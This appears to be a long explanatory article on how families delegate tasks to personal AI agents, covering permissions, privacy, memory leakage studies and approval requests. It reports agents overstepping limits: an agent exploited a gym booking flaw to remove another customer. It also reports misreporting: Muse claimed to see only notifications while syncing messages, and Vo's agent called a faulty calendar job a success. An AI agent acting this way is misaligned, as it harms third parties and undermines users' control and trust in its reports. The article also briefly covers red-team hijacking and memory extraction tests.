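Clearer permissions wouldn't have prevented every mistake. *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, says that Muse apparently suggested Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set for another item. Meta acknowledged that error. After the keyboard sale, Robb made a rule that Muse must check with him before agreeing to any pickup, but this also depends on the agent following instructions, unless the software enforces the rule separately.

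The buyer later came back and bought something else from Robb.

### The gym booking

Robb could have authorised everything in the sale except the false statement. In an Australian case that ABC News reported in August 2026, an agent gave its user another customer's place on a waiting list, which the user had no right to give away.

The Indian Express retells the ABC report of a man who asked his OpenClaw agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, to book him into his gym's popular morning classes. Within minutes the agent said it had found a way to book several weeks ahead, far beyond the gym's limit. The man was fourth on the waiting list for a class that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent used a weakness in the booking software to remove the person in first place. It described this as a test of the system and told him he was now third. He told it to undo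 the change, and it replied that it couldn't.

The accounts differ on how far the first step went. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent booked the user into classes months beyond the limit, but the message from the story reproduced in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) mentions only finding a way to do so. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had responded to questions, so the story rests mostly on the user's account.

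If the account is right, the agent made an ordinary mistake in treating the man's question as an order. It also tested the weakness on a real booking, so the test itself removed another customer from the list. A human assistant would probably have answered, "Only by pushing somebody else off the list." The man could then have said no, and the other customer would have kept the place.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, responded with a public notice. ASD (2026) calls this behaviour specification gaming, which means technically achieving an objective through a loophole that conflicts with the user's intention. Strictly, the agent didn't achieve the objective, since the man had asked about the top of the list and came third. The agency advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review the agents' actions, particularly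 when other people or outside services are involved.

Almost anyone would have considered booking a gym class low-risk. The man worked in the AI industry and still didn't foresee what the agent would do. He could have told it to use only the normal booking process and leave other people's bookings alone, but few people would think to add that.

A user who wouldn't ask an agent to cheat can ask for a result and leave the method open. Köbis and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025). In the basic task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine by giving it explicit rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Cheating increased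 when people could use examples or a general goal to bring it about without explicitly asking for it.

The researchers also had people write plain-language instructions for language models and human agents. People didn't consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked the humans to. But when the instructions were fully dishonest, the models were far more likely than the humans to carry them out. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions made the models less likely to comply, though they usually didn't eliminate the problem.

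These were experiments with small payments, and the machines had no access to anyone's email or bookings. But the results weaken the defence that a user never told the agent to break the rules, which someone might offer after a case like the gym booking. In the experiments, leaving the method open made cheating easier. Nothing in the reports suggests that the Australian user wanted the other customer removed, and he tried to reverse the removal.

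### When delegation is worthwhile

A simple rule can help a user decide what to hand over. Delegate when

S > R + p · L

where S is the time saved, R is the cost of reviewing the agent's work, p is the probability of an error that gets past the review, and L is the loss if one does. All the costs have to be in the same unit, and minutes work well enough.

The figures below are illustrative, not measurements. Each reminder row covers one reminder, and each sale row covers a whole sale.

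| Task | S | R | p | L | R + p · L | Delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prayer reminder | 1 | 0.1 | 2% | 10 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Ramadan dawn reminder, timetable unchecked | 1 | 0.1 | 2% | 120 | 2.5 | No |
| Ramadan dawn reminder, timetable checked once | 1 | 0.43 | 0.2% | 120 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Online sale, no questions | 30 | 0 | 5% | 1,200 | 60 | No |
| Online sale, three questions to the seller | 30 | 6 | 0.5% | 1,200 | 12 | Yes |

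For the ordinary reminder, the user spends a few seconds looking at a message that arrives in the family group anyway. In Ramadan, a wrong dawn time can affect the fast, so the loss is larger and the same error rate becomes unacceptable. The user can fix this by spending ten minutes comparing the agent's timetable with the one the family follows. Spread over 30 mornings, the check adds 0.33 minutes to each reminder. (Some families would refuse to put a price in minutes on a religious duty. They can treat a correct timetable as a condition and use the rule for everything else.)

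The sale follows the same pattern. If the agent asks no questions, the expected loss is twice the time saved. If it asks about the price, the address and the pickup time, at two minutes each, the user still comes out 18 minutes ahead. The choice is often how much to delegate, and a few well-placed questions can preserve most of the time saved at much lower risk.

The same reasoning works for a single action. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) traces it to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who argued in 1999 that an automated assistant should weigh the expected loss from acting against the loss from deferring to the user. A wrong answer to "Is this still available?" might waste five minutes. At an error rate of 1%, the expected loss is three seconds, so interrupting the user for two minutes isn't worth it.

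The rule has two serious weaknesses. Users rarely know p and can't estimate a loss they haven't imagined. The rule also counts only the losses the user includes. The gym user lost almost nothing when the agent removed another customer, so a selfish calculation would have favoured delegating the task. L has to include losses to third parties, who have no say in how the user estimates it.

### What users want to approve

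Pochampally and colleagues tested which actions people want to approve. They surveyed 64 students at Virginia Tech and selected 20 of them, all computer science undergraduates, for individual sessions of about 45 minutes. All 20 had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. Each student gave OpenClaw the same five tasks in the same order, using invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the student rated the agent on seven scales from 1 to 5.

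| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted the agent to ask first significantly more for the email than for any other task, and they trusted it significantly less with the email than with any other task except the schedule. All 20 objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Eight were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file in their folder.

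The researchers call this reaction delegation regret. The user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without explicit authorisation. The researchers distinguish this regret from disappointment with a bad result and from confusion about what the agent did.

The students felt this regret even though the task was to draft *and send* the email. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send it but still thought there should be a review before the final step. If authority depends only on the words of the request, the agent had authority to send the email. But the students understood the instruction to include a chance to check the email first, much as Robb understood "Allow Always" to leave the final decision on each offer with him.

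Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the demand for approval depends on whether an action is irreversible and visible to outsiders, rather than on how high the stakes are. They point out that the assignment check had the highest stakes but produced little demand for approval. But the agent only identified the right file, without submitting it, and the student could check the answer, so the comparison with the email is between advice and action. They acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may reflect the email's quality.

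The fixed order could also have affected the ratings, and this version of OpenClaw sent emails without showing them to the user first. With 20 students from one department, the exact averages matter less than the fact that every student complained about the email. High stakes probably don't explain the complaint, since the students knew the message was going to a test account.

Afterwards, 18 of the 20 rated OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot and 14 rated it more capable. None refused to use it again. Nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks.

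### Whether delegation grows unnoticed

The students judged an agent after one session, but permissions at home build up over months. The worry is that they will expand because it's convenient, without the user ever really deciding to expand them.

Answering an approval request takes a few seconds now, while the harm it might prevent is unlikely and lies in the future, so choosing "always allow" is often reasonable for one type of action. But an agent can combine permissions. One that can message buyers and has a pickup address can arrange for a stranger to come to the house, even if the user never considered that possibility when granting either permission. When nothing goes wrong, the user has little reason to remove any permissions.

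Users may also lose track of the permissions they have granted. *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, in The Straits Times, describes internal posts by Meta employees that Reuters reviewed. One employee was startled when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She wrote that she hadn't given Muse access to other apps and didn't recall being asked. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Meta's spokesperson said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Under either account, Muse had access that she didn't know about, so she was in no position to limit it.

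The reply to this worry is that people learn an agent's limits by using it, and some evidence supports this. Robb set a stricter rule and later disconnected Muse from most of his apps. The gym user told ABC that the episode was a warning to use the agent responsibly. Glaser cut off Lollo's email access before anything had gone wrong. After less than an hour, the students wanted different rules for sending an email and searching a folder.

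Learning should work best for errors that are frequent and visible. A family soon notices reminders that never arrive. Users get much less warning of rare errors. With the illustrative 5% error rate for an unattended sale, 77% of sellers would complete their first five sales without an error (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), and many would conclude that the agent was safe. Users never see some errors. If the gym agent hadn't reported what it did, the man would have seen only that he had moved up the list.

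Robb and the gym user also learned only after someone else had lost something, an evening in Robb's case and a place in a class in the gym user's. What people learn may not last. Robb said he would consider reconnecting Muse, and he has since been testing another company's agent. Pochampally and colleagues leave open whether delegation regret fades with experience. Answering that would require following the same users for months and recording which permissions they add and remove.

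## Information that belongs to family, friends and guests

Muse gave the keyboard buyer Robb's own address, but much of the information a personal agent handles is about other people. A user who connects an inbox gives the agent every message in it from friends, teachers and relatives. A family calendar holds a husband's hospital appointments and a daughter's piano lessons. The user can accept the risks on their own behalf, but the husband and daughter haven't accepted them, and most of the people who wrote the emails don't know that the agent exists.

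Nobody could delegate an inbox if every correspondent had to consent first. People have long shown letters to a spouse or let a secretary open the post, and anyone who writes to a friend accepts that the friend may mention it to somebody. An agent differs because it can store the exact words for years, usually passes them through a company's computers, and can put them into a message to someone else months later. Third parties therefore need some protection short of a veto, based on which uses of their information they could reasonably expect.

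### One reminder, two groups

Contextual integrity is the view that information is shared properly when its flow fits the norms of the setting it came from. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set it out in a 2004 law review article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. In its later form, the theory describes a flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition of transfer (the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence or in return for a service).

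Suppose an agent sends a family group this reminder about the sunset prayer, Maghrib: "Maghrib is at 17:52. Nana's knee is bad, so we're praying at her flat." It then sends the same message to the user's work group by mistake.

| Parameter | Family group | Work group |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The agent, through the user's account | The same |
| Recipient | Relatives who pray together | Colleagues, perhaps a manager |
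| Subject | The user, the grandmother and the rest of the family | The same |
| Type of information | Religious practice, a health problem, where the family will be | The same |
| Condition of transfer | Relatives share such things so they can meet and help, and expect them to stay in the family | Colleagues share what the work requires |

The two messages contain the same information and differ only in who receives it and the condition under which it is shared. But the second message tells a manager the user's religion, and it tells people the grandmother has never met about her religion, health and whereabouts. Labelling the information "private" or "not private" therefore can't distinguish the two messages.

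The prayer time in a single reminder can reveal a person's religion, which can lead to them losing a job or, in some countries, put them in danger. A series of reminders can reveal more. If the agent asks each relative to confirm the dawn prayer and logs the answers, it creates an attendance record, and even the family group can be the wrong audience for it. A son who has stopped praying may not want his parents to read it. Muslim women don't perform the ritual prayers during menstruation, so a log in which a woman's prayers stop for several days each month shows her cycle to everyone with access to it.

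A weakness of the theory is that it starts from existing custom. In a household where a husband routinely reads his wife's messages, an agent that summarises them for him would fit the custom. Nissenbaum therefore also asks whether a custom serves the purposes of the setting and the interests of the people in it. This test helps in the husband's case, but relatives can still disagree about its result, and few families have had time to develop customs about agents.

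An AI agent posted the finances of Shane Mac, a startup chief executive in Nashville, to the wrong group chat. A Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint describes his two agents on Grok Bot, SpaceXAI's always-on service. "Personal CFO" had read-only access to his bank accounts, and "Chief of Staff" worked in his company's Slack, a workplace chat system. One of his employees alerted him that Personal CFO had posted his checking and savings balances in the team's chat, along with the construction costs of a house project and his recurring charges for Netflix and car insurance.

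Mac wrote afterwards that the agent had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly", and according to the story, the agent confused chat groups with similar names. The Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem. The read-only setting prevented the agent from moving money, but not from disclosing information it could read, such as a balance.

### Spouses

A spouse often helps run the household and benefits from the agent, so users easily assume the spouse agrees to its use. The assumption fails when one partner wants to keep something from the other, such as a present, a medical test or a letter to a divorce lawyer. If both can message the same agent, as Glaser's family can with Lollo, one partner may be able to ask it about the other.

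Spouses also depend on accurate shared records. *My 24 Hours with Clawdbot (aka Moltbot)* (Vo, 2026) is a first-hand account of an agent that damaged one. Claire Vo, a podcast host and software founder, installed OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, on an old laptop and gave it a separate email address. When it asked for permission to write to her personal calendar, she refused and had it create an event on its own calendar and invite her instead. She then gave it write access to the shared family calendar and asked it to add basketball games and recurring piano practices.

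The agent said in the chat that the work had gone well, but every event on the calendar was off by one day. Because the calendar tool couldn't create recurring events, the agent had added many separate ones, and it recreated some while Vo was deleting them. The agent explained that it had worked out the days of the week itself, although the calendar service supplied them. Such explanations aren't reliable evidence, but this one fits the constant one-day shift. Vo uninstalled the software after the test.

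The Lenny's Podcast page for *From skeptic to true believer* states that the agent "deleted her family calendar". Vo's January account, which is earlier and more detailed, describes wrong additions but no such deletion.

Vo had protected her own calendar better than her family's shared one. She doesn't mention asking her husband before granting the access, and he could have driven a child to a game on the wrong day. Contextual integrity doesn't cover this harm because no information reached the wrong person.

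### Children

Parents make decisions for young children and already give their children's details to schools and clubs. But an agent can keep these details after the reason for sharing them has passed. A note that a child wet the bed at six may still be in the agent's memory when the child is sixteen and would strongly object to it. Parents also have no authority to make these decisions for other people's children.

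Shalini Dinesh, who lives in Austin, had Muse coordinate her son's 13th birthday party at a paintball venue. According to Mint, it texted each parent a release form to sign and explained what the children should wear. It also looked for restaurants that could deliver food and accommodate the guests' allergies, and it chose the goody bags. But when two invited children had the same first name, the agent merged them into one guest, so only one appeared as coming. Dinesh caught the mistake because she checked the guest list herself. She also found that the agent needed a plain yes or no, so a reply such as "Oh great, see you there" didn't register.

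To do all this, an agent needs other parents' phone numbers, other children's names and some of their health information. A parent tells the host about a nut allergy so that the child can eat safely. Passing that information to the restaurant serves this purpose, but storing it after the party doesn't. Merging the names did no harm here, but the same mistake in the allergy list could have put a child in hospital.

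### Older relatives

A daughter might set up an agent to track her mother's medication, appointments and bills. The mother is still entitled to decide who learns about them. Her ability to decide may vary with the question and, if she has dementia, with the day. Someone who can no longer manage a bank account may still be clear that she doesn't want her son to hear about her incontinence.

When someone runs an agent for a relative, the usual difficulty is that the relative agrees to less than the agent goes on to do. A woman who says yes to "Shall I set up reminders for your tablets?" hasn't agreed to let the agent read her hospital letters or tell three siblings about a missed dose. The person who runs the agent may also stand to inherit from her, which is a reason to keep the agent out of her finances unless she has clearly asked for help with them.

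### Outside contacts

Friends, colleagues and other correspondents have the least control because they can't see the agent. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., was texting his podcast co-host about new iPhones when Muse suggested that their conversation would make a good column. It also flagged a message from his editor. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Aten remembered refusing it access to his messages. Muse claimed to have seen only notifications, but he found that it was syncing his message database and had reached row 187,462.

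Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that it was unclear how Muse got access, and that a Meta executive seemed to blame Aten. Even if Aten had accidentally given Muse permission, his co-host and his editor had not given theirs.

Encryption doesn't necessarily keep a sender's messages from the recipient's AI agent. After a Meta employee complained that Muse had read her sister's Signal message, Reuters worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, to reproduce the access. The Straits Times reports that Muse retrieved the text of Signal messages on an Android phone and an Apple laptop using permissions from its initial setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone. Signal encrypts a message on its way between two devices, but the recipient's device has to display it, and other software there may be able to read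 it. Apple has since restricted the route the testers used on the laptop. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, wants app developers to be able to mark their apps off-limits to agents, which would give senders some protection even when the recipient is careless.

### How often assistants reveal what they remember

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) used invented people to measure how often an assistant puts remembered information into the wrong message. Each of the 10 profiles contains about 147 facts on subjects such as health, money, legal trouble and relationships. The researchers gave a model all the facts as its memory and asked it to write to a particular recipient for a particular purpose, such as applying to a bank for a loan. Each profile came with about 46 such tasks, and the model wrote five versions of every message.

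GPT-5 labelled each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task, answering as three types of people who ranged from very protective of privacy to unconcerned about it. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. Another model then checked which facts each message contained.

The first metric, Violation@5, is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once across all five versions in a task where they didn't belong. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the model included.

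| Model | Violation@5 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The first column shows how often a fact was inappropriately revealed at least once, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of GPT-5's messages leaked something. As with daily reminders, a small error rate adds up over many repetitions. The average fact was inappropriate to share in about 26 tasks, or about 130 messages at five versions per task. If a model had, for illustration, a 0.2% chance of revealing the fact in each message, it would have a 23% chance of revealing it at least once. GPT-5's measured rate was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks with one version of each message, and 25.1% with five versions. The cumulative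 rate is the relevant one for an agent that writes on someone's behalf every day.

Many leaked facts were on the same general subject as the task. When GPT-5 wrote to a university's financial aid office, it included 82% of the necessary financial facts but also 14% of the financial facts it should have withheld. Other leaks were on unrelated subjects. One message gave a human resources department the case number of a divorce, and another told an emergency room about a withheld bonus. Violations also rose steadily as the researchers added irrelevant facts to the memory, so each relative whose details are stored there gives the model more to reveal.

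Each message was a single draft, written without tools or a real recipient, and the models are now more than a year old. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises the dataset because many memories make sense only together and much of the labelling is missing. Some of the gaps may be deliberate, since Mireshghallah and colleagues left disputed facts unlabelled, about 56 of the 147 facts in each task by their averages. The scores therefore exclude the cases that relatives would argue about.

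Training can lower the rate. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-4B, reached about 26% on the same metric after 48 tasks, while a version trained to distinguish between settings stayed below 5%. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that a model tuned to be more helpful may volunteer private details from memory, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested commercial products instead of bare models. In June and July 2026 they held about 3,800 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, using two invented people with distinctive personal details. The memory visible to users showed about 20% less than the products had stored. When the researchers pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember", Copilot stored 25% more personal details and Claude 15% more. A user who pastes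 in a relative's email for a summary could cause the same effect if the email includes "remember, Dad's operation is on Tuesday".

They also tested whether Gemini would disclose stored details when it sent an email, and measured a leakage rate of 31.9%. This was a proof of concept, and their threat model allows for outside text designed to extract the information. The figure therefore illustrates the risk from attacks and shouldn't be read as the leakage rate for ordinary family email.

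### Revealing too much and withholding too much

An assistant that never mentioned anyone's health would score perfectly on privacy violations, but it could order peanut noodles for a child with a nut allergy. Mireshghallah and colleagues therefore report completeness as well as violations. Both fell when they told GPT-5 to put privacy first and rose when the prompt stressed getting the task done.

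The trade-off is less strict across models. GPT-5 shared far more of the necessary facts than GPT-4o, but its violations were ten points higher, while Mistral 7B did badly on both measures. In another comparison, a version of Qwen-3 that reasons before answering leaked less than one that doesn't, and its answers were almost as complete. Better judgement can therefore improve both scores, but telling the same model to be careful mostly makes it say less.

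Tests with several users show the same tension. *GateMem* (2026), which examines memory shared by people with different access rights, found that a model could be so cautious that it withheld information from people entitled to it. Caution didn't guarantee secrecy either. In one failed answer about a patient's medication card, the system marked its reply as redacted but named two of the drugs and said a third wasn't on the card. *PiSAs* (2026), whose tests include the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, counts a run as failed if the system leaks inappropriate information or fails to gather information it needed.

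Whether an agent should share a family's information depends on the harm that could come from wrongly sharing it or wrongly withholding it. An agent should readily tell a restaurant about an allergy, because a child could be injured if the restaurant doesn't know. It has little reason to mention anyone's prayers to an employer unless the user is asking for time to pray.

### The household exemption in EU law

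Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't cover most family use of AI agents, because it exempts an individual's processing of personal data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Its explanatory recitals give private correspondence and address lists as examples, provided they have no connection to a professional or commercial activity. A parent whose agent keeps the family calendar and texts reminders to a private group doesn't need anyone's consent under the GDPR, though it may still be polite to ask.

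The exemption covers less than many people would guess. Bodil Lindqvist, a church volunteer in Sweden, built web pages at home for parishioners preparing for confirmation. She named colleagues and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption covers only private and family life, not publishing on the internet for an indefinite number of people. In 2018 it also refused the exemption for notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took about people they visited, because door-to-door preaching extends beyond the private sphere. Both rulings interpreted an earlier directive with almost the same wording.

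On this reasoning, a reminder in a private family group is exempt. A public profile that describes the prayers of identifiable relatives probably isn't, and neither is a message about them in a work chat that is part of the user's job. Indonesia, where the AI-Noon family would look for protection, has a similar household exemption in its 2022 law, but that law lists religion as general personal data, while the GDPR gives religious belief special protection.

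The household exemption covers the user but not the provider. The GDPR still applies to companies that supply the means for household processing. A company that decides for its own purposes what to keep, or trains models on messages, is a controller, the party that decides why and how data is processed. It needs a legal ground for processing the grandmother's data as well as the user's. To process data about her religion, it would often need her explicit consent, which the user can't give for her by ticking a box. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that special protection extends to data that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, so "remind Nana before Maghrib" may qualify even though it doesn't state her religion.

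If the company only follows the user's instructions, it may count as a processor, with narrower duties such as keeping the data secure. The company behind a personal agent is hard to classify because the user chooses the task but the company designs the agent's memory.

The grandmother has her own rights against a data controller, including the right to ask for deletion. To use that right, she would have to know about the agent, and the company would have to find her in someone else's notes, where she may appear only as "Nana". Running OpenClaw at home keeps the notes in the house, but each request still goes to the company that provides the model unless the model runs there too.

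### Separating, asking and deleting

A family can reduce these risks by splitting the work between agents, but only if the split limits what each agent can access. Mac had two agents with different names and jobs. *Grok Bot explained*, a blog post by the software vendor eesel AI, says a user's Grok Bots share one computer and its saved logins, so any of them could use an account the user had connected for another. That would explain how an agent for personal finances could post to a company's Slack, though nobody has confirmed it.

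Vo's later setup had more separation. Her March guide, *OpenClaw* (Vo, 2026), recommends a dedicated computer, a separate email address for the agent and read-only access to the user's calendar. By then she ran nine agents across several machines. In September, she wrote that she had moved all of them to Grok Bot, for work, family and fun. If eesel AI's description is right, she gave up some of that separation for convenience.

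With separate memories, the software can check who will receive a message before it selects notes for the model, so the model can't repeat notes it never received. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes such an audience boundary that works with any model. For the prayer reminder, the model would receive the family's notes only when writing to the family group. However, someone has to set the boundaries, and an agent without access to the allergy list when it writes to a restaurant may order the wrong food.

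Asking relatives works well inside a household. Under a standing instruction for Fridays in Vo's guide, the agent messages her and her husband together, settles who will collect which child, and asks both to confirm before it updates the shared calendar. This catches wrong entries and gives her husband a say in the calendar. Whether relatives agree to the agent itself needs a separate conversation about what it reads, what it keeps and who else can see that information. They must also be able to refuse without losing anything important. If a grandmother doesn't want the agent's messages, somebody can phone her before prayers. Nobody can have that conversation with everyone in an inbox, so for email it makes more sense to restrict what the agent reads, as Glaser did when he disconnected his account.

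Deletion is the least dependable remedy. In tests by Jarin and colleagues, deleting everything greatly reduced what the products disclosed, but all five still revealed some of the deleted details, including some about health. On a shared account, another family member could see them. One reason deletion can fail, according to *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), is that an agent may have copied the information into summaries, caches and other derived files, which remain when the user deletes the original. No setting can take back what other people have already read, as at least one of Mac's employees had.

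## How users keep control: rules, approvals and records

Users can't undo every mistake an agent makes, so the best time to control it is before it acts. Access limits, written rules, approval requests and automated checks can all apply before an action takes effect. Afterwards, the user can review a record of the agent's activity, sometimes undo the action, and turn the agent off. OpenAI's dots have a version of nearly all of these controls, but some work much better than others.

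### Limited access

The surest way to stop an agent from sending messages is to give it no tool that sends them. No wording in an email can get the model around this limit, because a request for a missing tool fails. When one of OpenAI's dots has no task, it does what the company calls proactive research, looking through the user's connected apps for something useful to do. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that the tools for this research are read-only, so the dot can't send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser. In OpenAI's example, a dot noticed that a tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice, and sent it after the tester approved.

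Dots can also sign in to websites with saved passwords that the model never receives. This keeps the passwords out of the model's text, where they might leak into a message, but it doesn't limit what a dot can do once it has signed in.

Muse's read-only email setting is a similar limit. OpenClaw largely leaves such limits to the user, who decides which accounts to connect and which computer to run it on. KrauseFx set his own limit by giving his AI travel agent read-only files instead of access to his inbox. A dot uses a cloud computer, so it can't access the files on the user's laptop unless the user connects the laptop too.

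In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that ran errands in a browser. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advised people to give it the minimum access a task required. OpenAI's help pages also tell users to enable only the apps they need for the current task, enter sensitive information themselves and log out afterwards. This advice works well for single errands, but an always-on agent needs the same apps every day to follow its standing instructions, so the user has to judge those permissions together.

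Tight limits also make an agent less useful. According to Mint, Jesse Levey, who founded a health company in the San Francisco Bay Area, wanted Muse to manage his three children's schedules. He started entering a typical week, then realised Muse would also need information from sources such as the ski team's calendar app and the group chats where parents arrange carpools. He estimated that perhaps 65 apps were involved. When he asked Claude for a more powerful agent that would still meet his privacy concerns, it recommended a part-time human household manager.

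### Written rules

Rules govern what an agent may do with the access it has. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026), a user can sort a dot's actions into those it may take on its own, those that need approval and those it may never take. A family might let the agent send prayer reminders to one group chat, require approval for messages to anyone else, and block it from deleting calendar entries.

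Users can also write rules in plain words. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests telling the dot that a budget doesn't authorise a purchase, that approval of one message doesn't cover later ones, and that a single request shouldn't turn into continuous monitoring. A considerate human assistant would probably know all this, but writing it down takes a few minutes and leaves the model less to infer.

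A written rule doesn't restrict access, however, as Tom's Guide warns about privacy instructions. The model receives the rule as text and may fail to follow it. Even rules trained into a model can fail. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts. The company's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that it correctly refused 89% of the time in tests. Newer models may do better, but a family that never wants an agent to move money should keep the bank login away from it.

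Users can test whether a rule works. For example, they can block a dot from sending email and then ask it to email them. If the email arrives, the block has failed. If it doesn't, the software may have enforced the rule, or the model may just have followed it that time.

A dot can also exceed its authority when the user changes the rules. Suppose a user lets a dot text the guests about Friday's dinner, then takes over the guest list on Wednesday. If the dot texts the guests on Thursday, it exceeds its authority, even though it still has the same access. OpenAI tested dots on sequences of tasks in which the authorisation changed along the way. Mint reports that the company found some scope violations (actions beyond what the user had authorised) of moderate severity, but no severe ones and no data theft. Without a rate, a user can't tell whether to expect such a violation every week or every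 few years. OpenAI also graded the severity itself, and a family might consider a message to the wrong relative more serious than a tester would.

Rules that reduce interruptions need particular care. A user who tells an agent to skip routine progress reports would do well to add that it must still report unexpected effects, such as a cancelled booking or a message to someone new. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI changed the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, so that users can explicitly override the principle that a model should control and communicate side effects. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he relays a Claude model's view that it makes no practical difference.

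### Approval requests

Requiring approval prevents a mistake only if the agent asks for it and the user notices the problem. Companies can train agents to ask and test whether they do. Dots need explicit consent before they change a password or permanently delete data. OpenAI also had testers try to hijack dots and extract sensitive information, and reported that the way dots ask for confirmation needed improvement.

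According to the 2025 system card, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of limitations in the test. For critical actions, the rate was 100.0% for financial transactions and for changes to who can open a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. OpenAI also switched memory off at launch and added a "Watch Mode", which paused the work if the user stopped watching while the agent was logged in to something sensitive, such as an email account. Dots have a memory and are meant to work while the user does something else, so users have to rely more on approvals to keep control.

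If the agent asks for approval before making a share *a* of its mistakes, and the user catches a share *c* of those, the requests stop *a* × *c* of all mistakes. For example, if the agent asks about 91% of its mistakes and a distracted user catches 20% of those, the requests stop 18% of all mistakes. Having the agent always ask would raise that only to 20%, while having the same agent but a user who catches 90% of the mistakes it asks about would raise it to 82%.

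Approval requests can also fail to prevent unwanted purchases. Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, uses an agent from the startup Instinct through her iPhone's Messages app. She told the Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by Mint, that it works perfectly 90% of the time. After returning a swimsuit, she asked the agent for alternatives from the same site. It sent her a link to approve a bikini. She says she never approved it, but the shop emailed her to confirm the purchase, which she couldn't cancel.

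Benning's explanation is that Instinct sends an approval link for anything involving a credit card, and this purchase used store credit. If she is right, the software tied the request to the method of payment, although the decision that mattered to her was whether to buy a bikini. (The account is hers alone, and it leaves open why the agent first sent a link and then went ahead without an answer.)

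The same weakness can appear in any product with several ways to pay. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet require approval and a biometric check, such as a fingerprint. But a dot can also make approved purchases with cards the user has saved on shops' websites. Tom's Guide therefore recommends one spending rule for every payment method, including free trials and subscriptions.

Some commitments involve no payment at first. While Benning was in New York, her agent told her it had gone ahead and booked a restaurant for an evening when it knew she had other plans. The restaurant charged $50 a head for no-shows. An approval request triggered by payment would have come too late, because the booking created the risk of a fee. Similarly, in the keyboard sale, the permission covered messages, but the seller cared about the promises in them.

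### When approving becomes a habit

People who approve hundreds of harmless actions may stop reading the requests. The best data on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which until August 2026 asked users by default to approve individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests.

A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because an attentive user would approve 97% of actions if 97% were fine. Users' other behaviour is stronger evidence. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual actions, so they seem to think harder about a whole plan than about one step in it, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. At some point, 62% of users had switched off the approval system or clicked "don't ask again" for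 commands.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful would run, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

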